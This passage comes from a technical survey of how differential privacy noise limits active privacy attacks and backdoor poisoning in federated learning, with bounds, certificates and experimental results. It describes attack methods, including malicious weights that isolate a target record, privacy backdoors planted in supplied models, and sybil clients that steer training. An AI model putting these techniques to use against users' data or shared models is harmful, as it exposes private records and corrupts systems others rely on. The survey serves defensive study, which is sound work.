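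The fourth remedy uses attested hardware, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrators cannot read or alter. The processor can prove to a phone exactly which program it is running. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) proposes this design partly because cryptographic aggregation is vulnerable to sybils. The program adds all the noise itself, so a lone honest client among 99 fakes gets noise with the full standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Clients have to trust the chip instead of each other, but attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware through side channels such as timing or power use.

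### What deployed systems offer

In June 2023, Google launched an English next-word model for US Gboard users that combined secure aggregation, distributed DP and noise added by the server. Zhang and colleagues write that the distributed noise adds protection "even against a malicious server", but the sybil attack shows that this protection can be weak. They also state that secure aggregation assumes an honest-but-curious server and enough honest participants.

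*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) explains how Gboard, by March 2025, was using attested hardware to discover new words that people type. Each phone encrypts its words and attaches a list of the processing steps it permits. A key service, which also runs on attested hardware, releases the decryption keys only to a protected program that carries out those steps. The program counts the words, adds noise and publishes only words whose noisy count passes a threshold. Outsiders can inspect the source code and check a public log of the programs in use. The key service also prevents anyone from running the same analysis repeatedly to average out the noise.

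The earlier system used local DP with a very loose ε of 10 per device per day. The new one has an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week, and in two days it found 3,600 Indonesian words that the keyboard had been missing. The old guarantee held whatever happened on the server, while the new one holds only if the hardware and the published program work as intended.

Google has since extended the approach to other kinds of analytics. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (October 2025) describes a language model that runs inside the protected hardware and sorts people's conversations with AI tools by topic or mood, with noise added to the totals. Tandon (2026) presented the system again in June 2026 in *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*. A few days earlier, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) had announced a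 design that combines attested hardware with a new secure aggregation protocol, so clients don't have to rely on the hardware alone.

All of these systems compute statistics, and none was announced as a system for training a shared model. Van Overveldt and Ramage expected to apply the technique to Gboard's model training "soon". That would be the first of these deployments to directly address the attacks described here.

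## How does noise limit what an active attacker can learn?

Most of the attacks described so far make one record dominate an update or separate it from the others. Clipping and noise restrict both methods because they limit how much any one record can change the update, whatever weights the client received. A dishonest server can still pick the weights that reveal the most, but if clients clip properly and add enough noise, the leakage cannot exceed the limit set by ε and δ.

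### Why tampering cannot raise the limit

Suppose a client wants to protect each of its training records. In each round it receives weights w, calculates the gradient of each record z in its batch, clips each gradient to length C and adds them up. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every value:

g = Σ clip(∇L(w, z)) + noise

Researchers call this procedure differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Malicious weights w can make one record's gradient a thousand times as long as the others, but clipping cuts its length to C. Adding or removing one record therefore changes the sum by at most C, whatever w is. Since the noise has a standard deviation of σ times this maximum, the round's privacy guarantee does not depend on w.

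Averaging noisy copies of a record from many neurons does not help the server, because clipping limits the combined length of the copies. With C = 1 and σ = 1, a single neuron gives a signal of 1 and noise of 1. A hundred neurons with equal copies give signals of 0.1 each, and averaging them reduces the noise to 0.1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is still 1.

The server also sees many rounds and can choose each round's weights in light of what it has already learned. Privacy losses still add up in a predictable way: T rounds that each satisfy ε satisfy at most Tε together, even against an attacker who adapts. For DP-SGD the total grows more slowly. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the approximation

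ε ≈ q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / σ

where q is the probability that a given record enters a round's batch. Nothing the server does with the noisy updates afterwards can increase the leakage. Danger (2022), in *Differential Privacy*, calls this property robustness to post-processing, and it covers gradient inversion, image generators and any method that someone invents later.

### What the argument depends on

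Noise gives the intended privacy guarantee only if the client actually clips each record's gradient, which is uncertain if the server's operator supplies the client's training program. In *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023) point out that clients usually rely on the server even to set ε and choose how noise is added. Batch normalisation also breaks the guarantee. It lets one record affect the gradients of all the others in the batch, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that record's total effect.

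To limit what an active attacker can learn, enough of the noise must come from a source that the attacker can neither control nor work out. Central DP therefore cannot defend against a dishonest server, and distributed noise falls short when sybils leave out their shares. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes a subtler failure in DP-FTRL, a training method that correlates noise across rounds to reduce the loss of accuracy. A server that controls sybils can repeat a round with different participants, use the correlations to work out the earlier noise, and recover the raw updates.

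The accounting must also match how sampling was actually done. User-level guarantees for phones often assume that the server draws participants at random, which keeps q small. If ε is calculated for a phone that joins one round in a hundred, but the server picks that phone every round, the formula above gives an ε about a hundred times the stated one. The server can't raise ε this way when a client draws its own batches and protects each record separately, because the client then controls q.

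### What ε means for a membership attack

An attacker who asks whether a record was in the training data answers "yes" for some outputs and "no" for the rest. Let O be the set of outputs that lead to a "yes". If the record was in the data, the probability of O is the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members the attacker identifies. If it was not, the probability of O is the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members the attacker mistakes for members. Putting both into the definition of DP gives

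TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Applying the definition to the "no" answers gives a companion bound:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

Both bounds always hold, so the lower one sets the limit. The table shows the results for an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, with δ small enough to ignore. The last column gives the highest possible accuracy, e^ε / (1 + e^ε), when half of the tested records are members.

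| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who wants few false alarms can do little better than chance. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, a server that isolated its victim and raised the loss on the target record reached 92.1% accuracy against clients that added no noise. If each record had truly been protected at ε = 1, accuracy could not have exceeded 73.1%. At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

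These figures are ceilings and do not predict how well an attack will do. They have to hold for every mechanism that satisfies the definition, and Gaussian noise protects better than the worst of these. If every record takes part in all T rounds, the exact limit under Gaussian noise is

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + √T / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard Gaussian falls below x. With δ = 10⁻⁵, an ε of 8 corresponds to a √T/σ of about 1.67, so the best possible attack identifies about 25% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. At ε = 1 the figure is 2.0%. Letting a server identify a quarter of members with so few errors is still poor protection, but it is far from the near-certainty that ε = 8 suggests on its own.

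### From membership to reconstruction

Rebuilding an unknown record is harder than recognising a known one, so a given ε should limit reconstruction more tightly. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, made this precise. Their attacker knows every training record except one, knows the training algorithm and has some idea of what the missing record might be. Let κ be the chance that this attacker would get close enough to the record with its best guess before seeing any output. After seeing the output of an ε-DP mechanism, its chance of success is at most

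κ · e^ε

Suppose a photo shows a car whose licence plate has four digits, and the attacker has no idea what they are, so κ is 1 in 10,000. The attacker's chance of naming the right number is at most 0.027% at ε = 1, 0.55% at ε = 4 and about 30% at ε = 8. If the attacker has already narrowed the plate down to ten candidates, the bound is 27% at ε = 1 and reaches 100% at about ε = 2.3, beyond which it sets no limit. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) notes that such bounds may mean little in isolation, because they depend heavily on the data and on what counts as a good reconstruction.

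If an attacker knows almost nothing about a detailed photo, κ is tiny and even a large ε can prevent reconstruction. Balle and colleagues tested this by training a neural network to reconstruct a missing training image from a classifier's weights. Without noise, the network produced recognisable MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photos. On MNIST, noise at a large ε prevented reconstruction and barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. Under stronger privacy, the network produced realistic digits that looked nothing like the missing one, so a realistic image is not proof of a successful attack.

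A federated server sees every round of training, not only the finished model. When Hayes and colleagues gave an attacker all the noisy gradients, gradient inversion at large ε reduced the reconstruction error by orders of magnitude compared with an attack on the finished model. Even so, the attack started to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. These thresholds don't justify choosing an ε of 100, because the attack used no prior knowledge about the target, which a real attacker might have.

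Hayes and colleagues therefore built a stronger attack that works from a shortlist of candidates. For each candidate, the attacker calculates the clipped gradient it would have produced in each round, takes the dot product with the noisy gradient observed in that round, and adds up the results over all rounds. Each round adds about C² on average to the right candidate's total. It adds less to the others, and close to zero if their gradients point in directions unrelated to the right candidate's. The attacker picks the candidate with the highest total.

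They also derived a tighter bound on the success rate of any such attack directly from the noise. When every record takes part in every round, this bound is the Gaussian formula above with κ in place of the false-positive rate. For ten candidates, where guessing would succeed 10% of the time, the bound is about 36% at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The κ · e^ε bound is 546%, which rules nothing out because it exceeds 100%. The table shows their results over 100 rounds with these settings.

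| Chance that a record enters a round | Highest possible success | Success of their attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20% | about 15% |
| 99% | about 35% | about 32% |

The attack comes close to the limit, so no attack can do much better in this setting. The two rows have the same ε but quite different risks, so ε alone does not determine how well a record resists reconstruction. A hospital that trains on all its records in every round is closer to the bottom row.

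*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) sets a limit on how accurate a reconstruction can be, instead of how often one succeeds. It assumes an attacker whose guesses are right on average, but acknowledges that real attackers are unlikely to be like this, because they can use general knowledge such as the smoothness of natural images. Hayes and colleagues also found that the minimum error it predicts is far below the error of the best attacks they tried.

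### Can a tampered model reach the limit?

The bounds by Hayes and colleagues depend only on clipping and noise, so they should also hold for malicious weights, but the experiments didn't test such weights. Attacks on ordinary finished models usually achieve much less than the theory permits. Many developers have concluded that the theory is too pessimistic and have accepted a large ε.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that this is unsafe if the attacker supplies the model. The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes a worst case in which one weight receives a large gradient if the target record is in the data and none otherwise. It also assumes that the attacker sees every noisy gradient. Feng and Tramèr created the first condition deliberately and dropped the second:

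1. The attacker sets the weights so that one neuron near the end of the model responds strongly to the target record and to nothing else.
2. The victim trains the model on its own data with DP-SGD. If the target is there, almost all of its clipped gradient goes to the weights attached to that neuron. If not, those weights receive only noise.
3. The attacker queries the finished model with the target record and checks how far the output has moved.

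Without noise, this kind of backdoor identified members with 100% accuracy. With DP-SGD, Feng and Tramèr used the attack's results to estimate how large ε must be, and their estimate was close to the value the theory guarantees. Tampering therefore caused nearly as much leakage as the guarantee allows, but not more.

In the experiment, a single victim adapted a pretrained image classifier, with part of the model frozen to make the backdoor easier to design. A federated server has more power because it sees an update in every round and can restore its malicious weights whenever training disturbs them, so it should be able to get at least as close to the limit. Feng and Tramèr cite the guarantee for Google's 2020 Spanish Gboard model, whose ε was above 8, as an example of one that would be unsafe with an untrusted model provider. The choice of ε matters much more against an active attacker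 than tests with passive attackers suggest.

### An attack on clients that add their own noise

Nguyen and colleagues report high success rates for active membership inference "under rigorous local differential privacy", which looks like a counterexample. In their attack, the server trains one neuron in the model's second linear layer to respond only to the target record. A first-layer neuron can't do this because it divides the inputs with a single flat boundary, so if it responds to the target, it also responds to some of the target's near neighbours. The second layer can combine several such boundaries to enclose the target. If the trained neuron's gradient is not zero, the server concludes that the client holds the record.

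Instead of using DP-SGD, each client in this study converts its images into lists of 512 features, randomly scrambles each record's features, trains on the scrambled records and sends the exact gradients. The unit of protection is therefore a single record. The server knows the scrambling method, so it generates many scrambled copies of the target and trains the neuron to respond to all of them.

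Without scrambling, the attack was right almost every time on three sets of images: CelebA (celebrity faces), ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The main tests used a scrambling method called BitRand:

| Stated ε | Attack accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Ceiling at the lowest ε in the row | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Moderate at ε = 1 | 73.1% | Severe loss of accuracy |
| 3 to 4 | At least 58% to 67%, depending on the images | 95.3% | Between the other rows |
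| 5 and above | At least 77%, rising to about 99% from ε = 9 | 99.3% | Acceptable accuracy |

These results don't contradict the theory, because an ε of 5 is weak protection. It allows one record to make an outcome up to 148 times as likely. In the experiment, noise that was weak enough to leave a useful model was too weak to stop the attack.

Results with another method, OME, do exceed the ceiling. The attack was about 90% accurate on CelebA and CIFAR-10 and over 95% accurate on ImageNet, and its accuracy hardly changed between ε = 1 and ε = 10. A true ε of 1 for each record would cap accuracy at 73.1%, so the stated ε must be wrong.

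The formula for OME shows how this can happen. OME writes the features as a long string of bits and flips some at random, but the amount of flipping depends mainly on α, a parameter separate from ε. If α is 100, a 1 in an even position stays a 1 about 99% of the time, while a 0 becomes a 1 about 1% of the time. That one bit can make an outcome about 100 times as likely, whereas ε = 1 allows a factor of about 2.7 for the entire record.

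BitRand, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, has a similar flaw. It sets only an upper limit on its own α, but its bits become less noisy as α falls, and with α close to zero the client reports every bit truthfully. The ε values in the table are therefore doubtful too, although the attack stayed below the ceiling. *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the success of a related attack by a dishonest server. It concludes that some risk remains under local DP and that the amount depends on ε, as the general ceiling suggests.

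Nguyen and colleagues also argue that DP-SGD would not stop their server, because it could average away the noise over many rounds. They calculate that this takes fewer than 100 rounds at an ε of 8 or more, but that ε covers only one round. By simple addition, 100 such rounds have a total ε of 800, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. A client that wanted an ε of 8 for all of training would have to add much more noise to each round or stop sooner. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that using eight neurons instead of one would cut the number of rounds to about ten, but this overlooks clipping, which limits the neurons' combined signal.

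Their other objection is that DP-SGD reduces accuracy too much. They cite earlier work in which a CIFAR-10 model needed an ε of at least 7.53 to reach a modest 66.2%. The loss is smaller for a model already trained on public images. Hayes and colleagues started with a model trained on ImageNet, retrained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, and reached 89.1% at ε = 10 and 61.9% at ε = 1, compared with 93.9% without noise. However, they had the whole dataset in one place. A client that adds all its own noise has far fewer records, so the noise would be much larger relative to the useful signal in its update.

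### Active attribute inference

An attacker may know most of a record and want only one missing detail, such as a patient's diagnosis. *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, by Gomes, Mendes and Vilela, adapts Nguyen's attack to infer that detail. The attacking server trains a neuron whose gradient is positive if the target has the attribute, negative if it does not, and close to zero for all other records. The server needs only the combined update, so secure aggregation does not stop the attack.

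In tests with ten clients on CelebA, the server tried to infer attributes such as whether a person was young or wore lipstick. Attacks were scored on a measure that counts only results with few false positives, and on which guessing scores 50%. The server scored around 80% or more for every attribute and above 90% at best. On a set of Android permission requests, it scored above 70% for only a few attributes.

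Gomes and colleagues describe DP as ineffective against such attacks without having tested it. They rely partly on Nguyen's results, which do not show that the guarantee fails. They also argue, correctly, that a neuron which responds to a single record has a small gradient, which clipping leaves unchanged. This does not help the attacker, because the noise is scaled to the clipping bound and does not shrink with the gradient. With C = 1 and σ = 1, a gradient of length 0.1 is a tenth of the noise on each value, so it is harder to detect than one that reaches the clipping bound.

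The guarantee does cover this kind of inference, because a missing attribute is part of one record. Danger gives a bound on how much an attacker's belief can change. If the attacker starts with a probability p that something is true of the record, then after seeing the output its probability is at most

e^ε · p / (1 + (e^ε − 1) · p)

Suppose one patient in ten has an illness. At ε = 1, the attacker's estimate of the probability that a given patient has it can rise from 10% to at most 23%. This assumes that the guarantee compares datasets in which one record has changed. Many guarantees instead compare datasets with and without the record. Changing a record then counts as removing one and adding another, which doubles ε to 2 and raises the limit to 45%.

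In the defence that Gomes and colleagues tested, clients compare each neuron's weights with those from the previous round and restore the old weights if the distribution has changed sharply. This detected nearly all the attacks and made them no more accurate than guessing. Nguyen and colleagues had considered malicious weights impossible to spot, but they compared them only with normal weights in general, not with the same neuron's earlier weights. Like the checks by Carletti and colleagues, this defence works only if clients take part repeatedly.

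### What the guarantee does not cover

Noise that hides one record may not hide a pattern shared by many records. Suppose a client clips each record's gradient to length C, sums the gradients, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 5C, which is strong protection for a single round. One record can shift the total by at most a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. But if a malicious model makes 100 records push the same neuron in the same direction, together they can shift the total by 20 standard deviations. The server then learns with near certainty that the client holds many such records, for example that a clinic treats many cancer patients. This doesn't violate the differential privacy guarantee, which covers only individual records.

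Group privacy extends the guarantee to k records, but the guarantee weakens quickly as k grows. ε becomes kε, and δ grows to as much as k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. For a person who has typed the same password 20 times, a sample-level ε of 1 becomes 20, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 485 million. Danger's version of the rule leaves δ unchanged, which is correct only when δ is zero.

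User-level DP fixes this by clipping the client's whole update. With a bound of S and noise of 5S in the total, the 100 records together can shift the result by at most a fifth of the noise, the same limit that applied to a single record before. The limit covers any fact that only one client's data could reveal, including what Alice looks like if all her photos are on one phone. It would therefore apply to Hitaj's attack on a class of faces.

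Differentially private noise does not hide what is true of many clients at once, whichever unit of privacy is chosen. Balle and colleagues distinguish reconstruction from property inference, in which an attacker learns a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records that come from a minority group. If a new slang word is popular across thousands of phones, a model that has learned this from them will reveal it, because the model is trained to learn such patterns. The same is true of a link between a symptom and a disease. An attacker who knows that someone has the symptom can then draw conclusions about that person's health, even if the person never took part in the training.

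## How does noise limit how far dishonest clients can steer the model?

Differential privacy limits how much any one client can change the probability of each possible trained model. This also restricts a client trying to plant a backdoor, because it has to make certain models more likely. The protection comes from clipping, which caps how far dishonest clients can move the model in one round, and from noise, which makes a small move hard to tell from chance.

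### What clipping does and what noise adds

Suppose the server clips each of m updates to length S and averages them. Whatever k dishonest clients send, together they add at most

k · S / m

to the average. (Compared with a run in which the same clients were honest, the difference can be twice as large, because each update can point the opposite way.) Clipping therefore rules out replacing the model in one round, since it undoes the attacker's multiplication by m.

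With m = 100, S = 1 and k = 5, the attackers can move the weights by at most 0.05 per round. To move them a distance of 2, they would have to push in the same direction for at least 40 rounds, while the honest clients' updates counteracted theirs.

With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise on each weight of the average has a standard deviation of 0.01. One dishonest client can shift the average by that amount, which is easily mistaken for noise, but five together can shift it by 0.05, which is hard to mistake for noise. The noise hardly hinders the five attackers because its standard deviation in the direction of the backdoor is still only 0.01. In a model with a million weights, the noise has a total length of about 10, or 200 times the attackers' shift, but nearly all of it is in directions that don't affect the backdoor.

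Attackers also benefit from repetition. Over 100 rounds, steady pushes of 0.05 can add up to 5, while independent noise adds up to only 0.1. A guarantee against poisoning must therefore use the ε for the whole of training, not for a single round.

Clipping alone gives no such guarantee, because it limits only how far the weights move, and a small move can still change the label of an input near the decision boundary. Adding noise to the clipped updates limits how much dishonest clients can change the probability of any given training outcome.

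### From privacy to a limit on poisoning

To compare datasets that differ in k clients, change one client at a time and apply the definition of differential privacy at each step. Each step multiplies the earlier terms by e^ε and adds another δ, which gives the group privacy guarantee:

Pr[M(d) ∈ O] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(d′) ∈ O] + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) used this reasoning to limit poisoning in centralised training. The attacker in the paper knows all the training data and the algorithm, but not the random noise the algorithm will draw. The attacker can add, delete or alter up to k training examples.

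The attacker's cost measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. For example, it could be the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoor fails. J is the average cost over all the noise that training might draw. If the cost is never negative and δ is zero, then

J(after the attack) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(before the attack)

The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative cost is the area under the curve showing the probability that the cost exceeds a, for each threshold a. Changing one example can shrink each of these probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so the average cost can shrink by at most the same factor. Repeating the argument k times, once for each changed example, gives the result.

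With user-level DP, the same formula applies, but with the number of dishonest clients in place of the number of examples. At ε = 0.5, one dishonest client can reduce the attacker's cost to no less than 61% of its starting value, four clients to no less than 14%, and ten to no less than 0.7%. To cut the cost to a tenth, the attacker needs at least five clients at ε = 0.5 and at least 24 at ε = 0.1.

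Ma and colleagues also proved a bound for negative costs, which applies when an attacker wants to increase some quantity. If that quantity is the attack success rate, k clients can multiply it by at most e^(kε). Both bounds always hold, so the stricter one sets the limit. The table shows both bounds for a backdoor that would work on 1% of inputs even without an attack, at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Dishonest clients | Smallest share of the cost that can remain | Highest success rate by group privacy | Highest success rate under Gaussian noise |
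|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 0.03 | 33% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 0.007 | 99.3% | 18% |

The last column uses the Gaussian formula from the previous section with the shift multiplied by k, and assumes that every client takes part in every round. The group privacy bound does not assume Gaussian noise, so it becomes very loose as k grows.

When δ is not zero, the bound also requires a highest possible cost, C̄:

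J(after) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(before) − C̄ · δ · (1 − e^(−kε)) / (e^ε − 1)

The extra term barely changes the table at δ = 10⁻⁵, but it has a large effect at δ = 0.0029, which some of the experiments below use. With that larger δ, an ε of 0.5 and a starting cost of 0.9 out of a possible 1, the bound falls to zero at eleven dishonest clients. Ma and colleagues note that an attacker with enough examples might then reduce its cost to zero, which is impossible when δ is zero.

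These bounds are very weak at the ε values used in real systems. McMahan and colleagues' next-word model had an ε of 4.6, so its guarantee would allow one phone among 763,430 to cut the attacker's cost by 99%. The phone's actual influence is surely far smaller, because clipping limits it to about a five-thousandth of S in any round the phone joins. Ma and colleagues' attacks also fell short of the theoretical limit, though they succeeded once the attacker could alter enough examples.

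### Two certificates for federated learning

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits, including attacks not yet invented, can do more than a stated amount of harm. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, derived two certificates from user-level DP. They assume that k clients can send anything, and that an honest server clips every update and adds the noise.

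The first, certified attack inefficacy, applies Ma's bound to clients instead of training examples. The second, certified prediction, guarantees that a particular input will keep its label. To use it, the server trains many models, each with fresh noise, averages their confidence in each class and picks the class with the highest average.

Let F_A be the average confidence in the top class and F_B the average for the runner-up. One dishonest client can at worst divide F_A by e^ε and multiply F_B by e^ε, with small corrections for δ. The label therefore cannot change if

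F_A > e^(2ε) · F_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ

For several dishonest clients, the label is safe as long as k is smaller than

K = (1 / 2ε) · ln[ (F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

Suppose the average confidence is 0.9 for the top class and 0.1 for the runner-up, and δ is small enough to ignore. At ε = 0.5, K is about 2.2, so the label withstands two dishonest clients. At ε = 0.1, it withstands ten. At ε = 8, the top class's average confidence would have to be about nine million times the runner-up's for the label to withstand even one.

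These formulas start from a model trained without the attack, which the server may never have. But the definition of differential privacy is symmetric, so if the condition holds for the models the server actually trained, then models trained without the attack would have given the same label.

### Why more noise can weaken a certificate

For a given starting cost, more noise always strengthens certified attack inefficacy, because it lowers ε, which makes e^(−kε) larger. But the certificate doesn't measure whether the model is useful, and a model that is almost pure noise is worthless even though it is hard to steer.

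Certified prediction depends on the model's confidence as well as on ε. In the example above, lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.1 raised K from 2.2 to 11, but only because the confidences stayed at 0.9 and 0.1. If the extra noise changes them to 0.54 and 0.46, K falls to 0.8 and the certificate does not cover even one dishonest client. The best ε is in between and differs from task to task.

In three two-class tasks, where guessing would be right about half the time, Xie and colleagues looked for the ε at which the certificate tolerated the most dishonest clients. The table gives that ε for each task.

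| Task | Clients in total | Clients per round | Best ε | Accuracy at that ε | Accuracy without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, zeros and ones | 200 | 20 | 0.63 | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, airplanes and birds | 200 | 40 | 0.15 | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| Tweets, positive and negative | 805 | 10 | 0.22 | about 55% | 64.3% |

Only the MNIST model is both useful and certified at its best ε, where it tolerates about four dishonest clients out of 200. The tweet model is barely better than guessing. The experiments also made it easy to keep ε low, because training lasted only three rounds on MNIST and the tweets, and one round on CIFAR-10, where the model had already been trained on similar pictures. With all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, reasonable accuracy required a larger ε, and the certified number of dishonest clients was small.

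Another test, on images of airplanes and birds, shows how quickly the certificate stops covering them. The server averaged 100 models, which gave more accurate predictions than a single noisy model. The last four columns give the share of test images that the models labelled correctly and the certificate covered.

| ε | Accuracy without an attack | 2 dishonest clients | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
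| 0.77 | 88.1% | 17.7% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.53 | 86.5% | 37.8% | 11.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.32 | 85.2% | 48.5% | 21.9% | 0.35% | 0% |

The certificate guarantees almost nothing against five dishonest clients, which are 2.5% of the total. The attacks the researchers tried did much less harm than the certificate allows, and accuracy stayed above 82% in all of them, even with ten dishonest clients. The gap may exist partly because the attacks could have been stronger and partly because group privacy gives a loose bound.

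The certificate also weakened when clients held very different data, because the shared model's predictions were then less confident. At the same ε, clipping the whole update to a fixed bound tolerated the most attackers on MNIST, while clipping to the median length of the clients' updates did better on the other two tasks.

Averaging many models weakens the privacy guarantee because each training run uses the clients' data again. By simple addition, 1,000 runs at ε = 0.63 have a total ε of 630. Xie and colleagues describe a version with a total of about 10, from 70 runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.145 each. It tolerated up to four dishonest clients, but with only 80% statistical confidence. With so few runs, the estimate of the model's average confidence in each class has a margin of error of about 0.11, compared with 0.05 for 1,000 runs at 99% statistical confidence.

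An operator that trains and releases one model avoids this drawback. The limit on the attacker's average cost still applies, but there is no guarantee that any particular label will stay the same under attack.

### A certificate without differential privacy

Noise that is too weak to hide a client can still support a certificate. In *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the server combines the updates as usual, clips the weights of the whole shared model to length ρ, and adds noise to them. After training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, which vote on each input.

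CRFL certifies a radius for each input, which is how far the attackers can alter the poisoned training examples without changing the input's predicted label. They might, for example, add a pattern of pixels to their images. The radius grows with the noise and with the margin of the vote. It shrinks when there are more attackers, when they poison a larger share of their data, or when they multiply their updates by a larger factor.

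This guarantee is much narrower than a limit on what arbitrary clients can do. The proof assumes that all the dishonest clients attack once, in the same round, and that the multiplying factor is known. It also requires a convex loss, which has no misleading local minima. Logistic regression, the simple model used in the experiments, has a convex loss, but neural networks do not.

In the proof, every clean round after the attack multiplies the remaining difference between the poisoned and clean models by at most

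2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. If ρ/σ is 2, this factor is about 0.95, and less than 1% of the difference remains after 100 rounds. In theory, then, enough clean training erases a backdoor of any size. But ρ is the length of all the weights together. In a model with 10,000 weights, a ρ/σ of 2 means noise about 50 times as long as the weights themselves. A useful model needs a far larger ρ/σ, and the factor is then so close to 1 that later rounds barely help. In the experiments the largest certified radius did not grow with more rounds, which the researchers put down to numerical error in computing Φ.

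CRFL's noise can reduce accuracy substantially even when nobody relies on the certificate. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a newer backdoor and found that noise that stopped the attack in most rounds also reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by nearly half.

### Tighter certificates

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the effect of noise more precisely than a single pair of ε and δ can. It uses a privacy profile, which gives the smallest possible δ for every ε. The method tracks the profile through all the steps of DP-SGD and treats added and removed examples separately. The resulting certificate is the best possible for an analysis that uses only the clipping, the noise and the sampling of batches.

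The paper's main CIFAR-10 test used a noise multiplier of 3, batches of 128 from 50,000 images, and eight passes through the data. With this much noise and such small batches, DP-SGD behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise, which makes the gain easy to estimate. Suppose 90% of training runs give the same label in a two-class task. Under the Gaussian approximation, that label withstands about 26 added or removed examples, while the formula for K, with ε about 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁵, would certify only seven.

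The same paper corrects an error in a certificate that Liu and colleagues published in 2023. They assumed in their proof that several altered examples could move the summed gradient no further than one could. But r examples can move it r times as far, so the earlier certificates overstated the model's robustness.

The certificate also covers attackers who alter both the training data and the test input, as in a backdoor attack that uses a trigger. The server adds noise to each test input too, which lets the certificate hold for triggers up to a certain size. The certificate applies to centralised training and counts individual examples. The same mathematics should work for whole clients if an honest server clips their updates, but the paper does not test that. The method still requires training many models.

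Voting can certify predictions without noise. In *FLCert* (2022), the server trains many shared models, each with a different group of clients, and takes a majority vote. Suppose 1,000 clients form 100 separate groups, and 70 of the models vote for the right label and 30 for another. Each dishonest client can corrupt only its own group's model, so 19 of them can at most narrow the vote to 51 against 49. *FLCert* proves that its certificate cannot be improved without assumptions about how the models are trained.

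*CARVY-FL* (2026) mixes dissimilar clients within each group so that the groups resemble one another. This widens the margin of the vote, and the paper reports better certified accuracy than *FLCert*. Voting can tolerate many more dishonest clients than the DP certificates do, but it gives honest clients no privacy guarantee, and each model is trained on data from only a fraction of the clients.

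### What the certificates assume

The user-level certificates assume central DP, in which a server sees each update, clips it and adds noise honestly. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot clip individual updates because it cannot see them. Neither kS/m nor the bounds derived from it then apply, unless the protocol can check the length of masked updates.

The unit of protection also has to match the attack. Xie, Li and colleagues also derived certificates for sample-level DP, in which each of ten clients clips and adds noise during its own training. Here k is the number of poisoned records, and the certificate holds only if even dishonest clients run the training program correctly. On MNIST, at an ε of about 0.4, it tolerated around 12 poisoned records. At a similar ε, the user-level certificate tolerated about five dishonest clients, who together held about 1,250 records by the researchers'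 estimate. A dishonest hospital could poison thousands of its own records. It could also ignore the program and send a false update, which a sample-level certificate does not cover.

Finally, the certificates are meaningful only against a few attackers, and each sybil counts as one. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 phones out of a million. Group privacy guarantees that the attacker's cost stays above half its starting value only if ε for the whole of training is below 0.0007, which is far lower than any practical system achieves. Clipping still limits the attacker at this scale. If the server draws 5,000 phones at random for a round, about five will be dishonest, and together they can move that round's average by at most a thousandth of S.

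## How well has noise held up against backdoors in experiments?

Useful certificates require a small ε and cover only a few attackers, so experiments are the main evidence on how well noise works at practical settings. Researchers typically plant a backdoor while the system clips updates and adds noise, then measure the attack success rate and the model's accuracy on its main task.

### Early tests of clipping and noise

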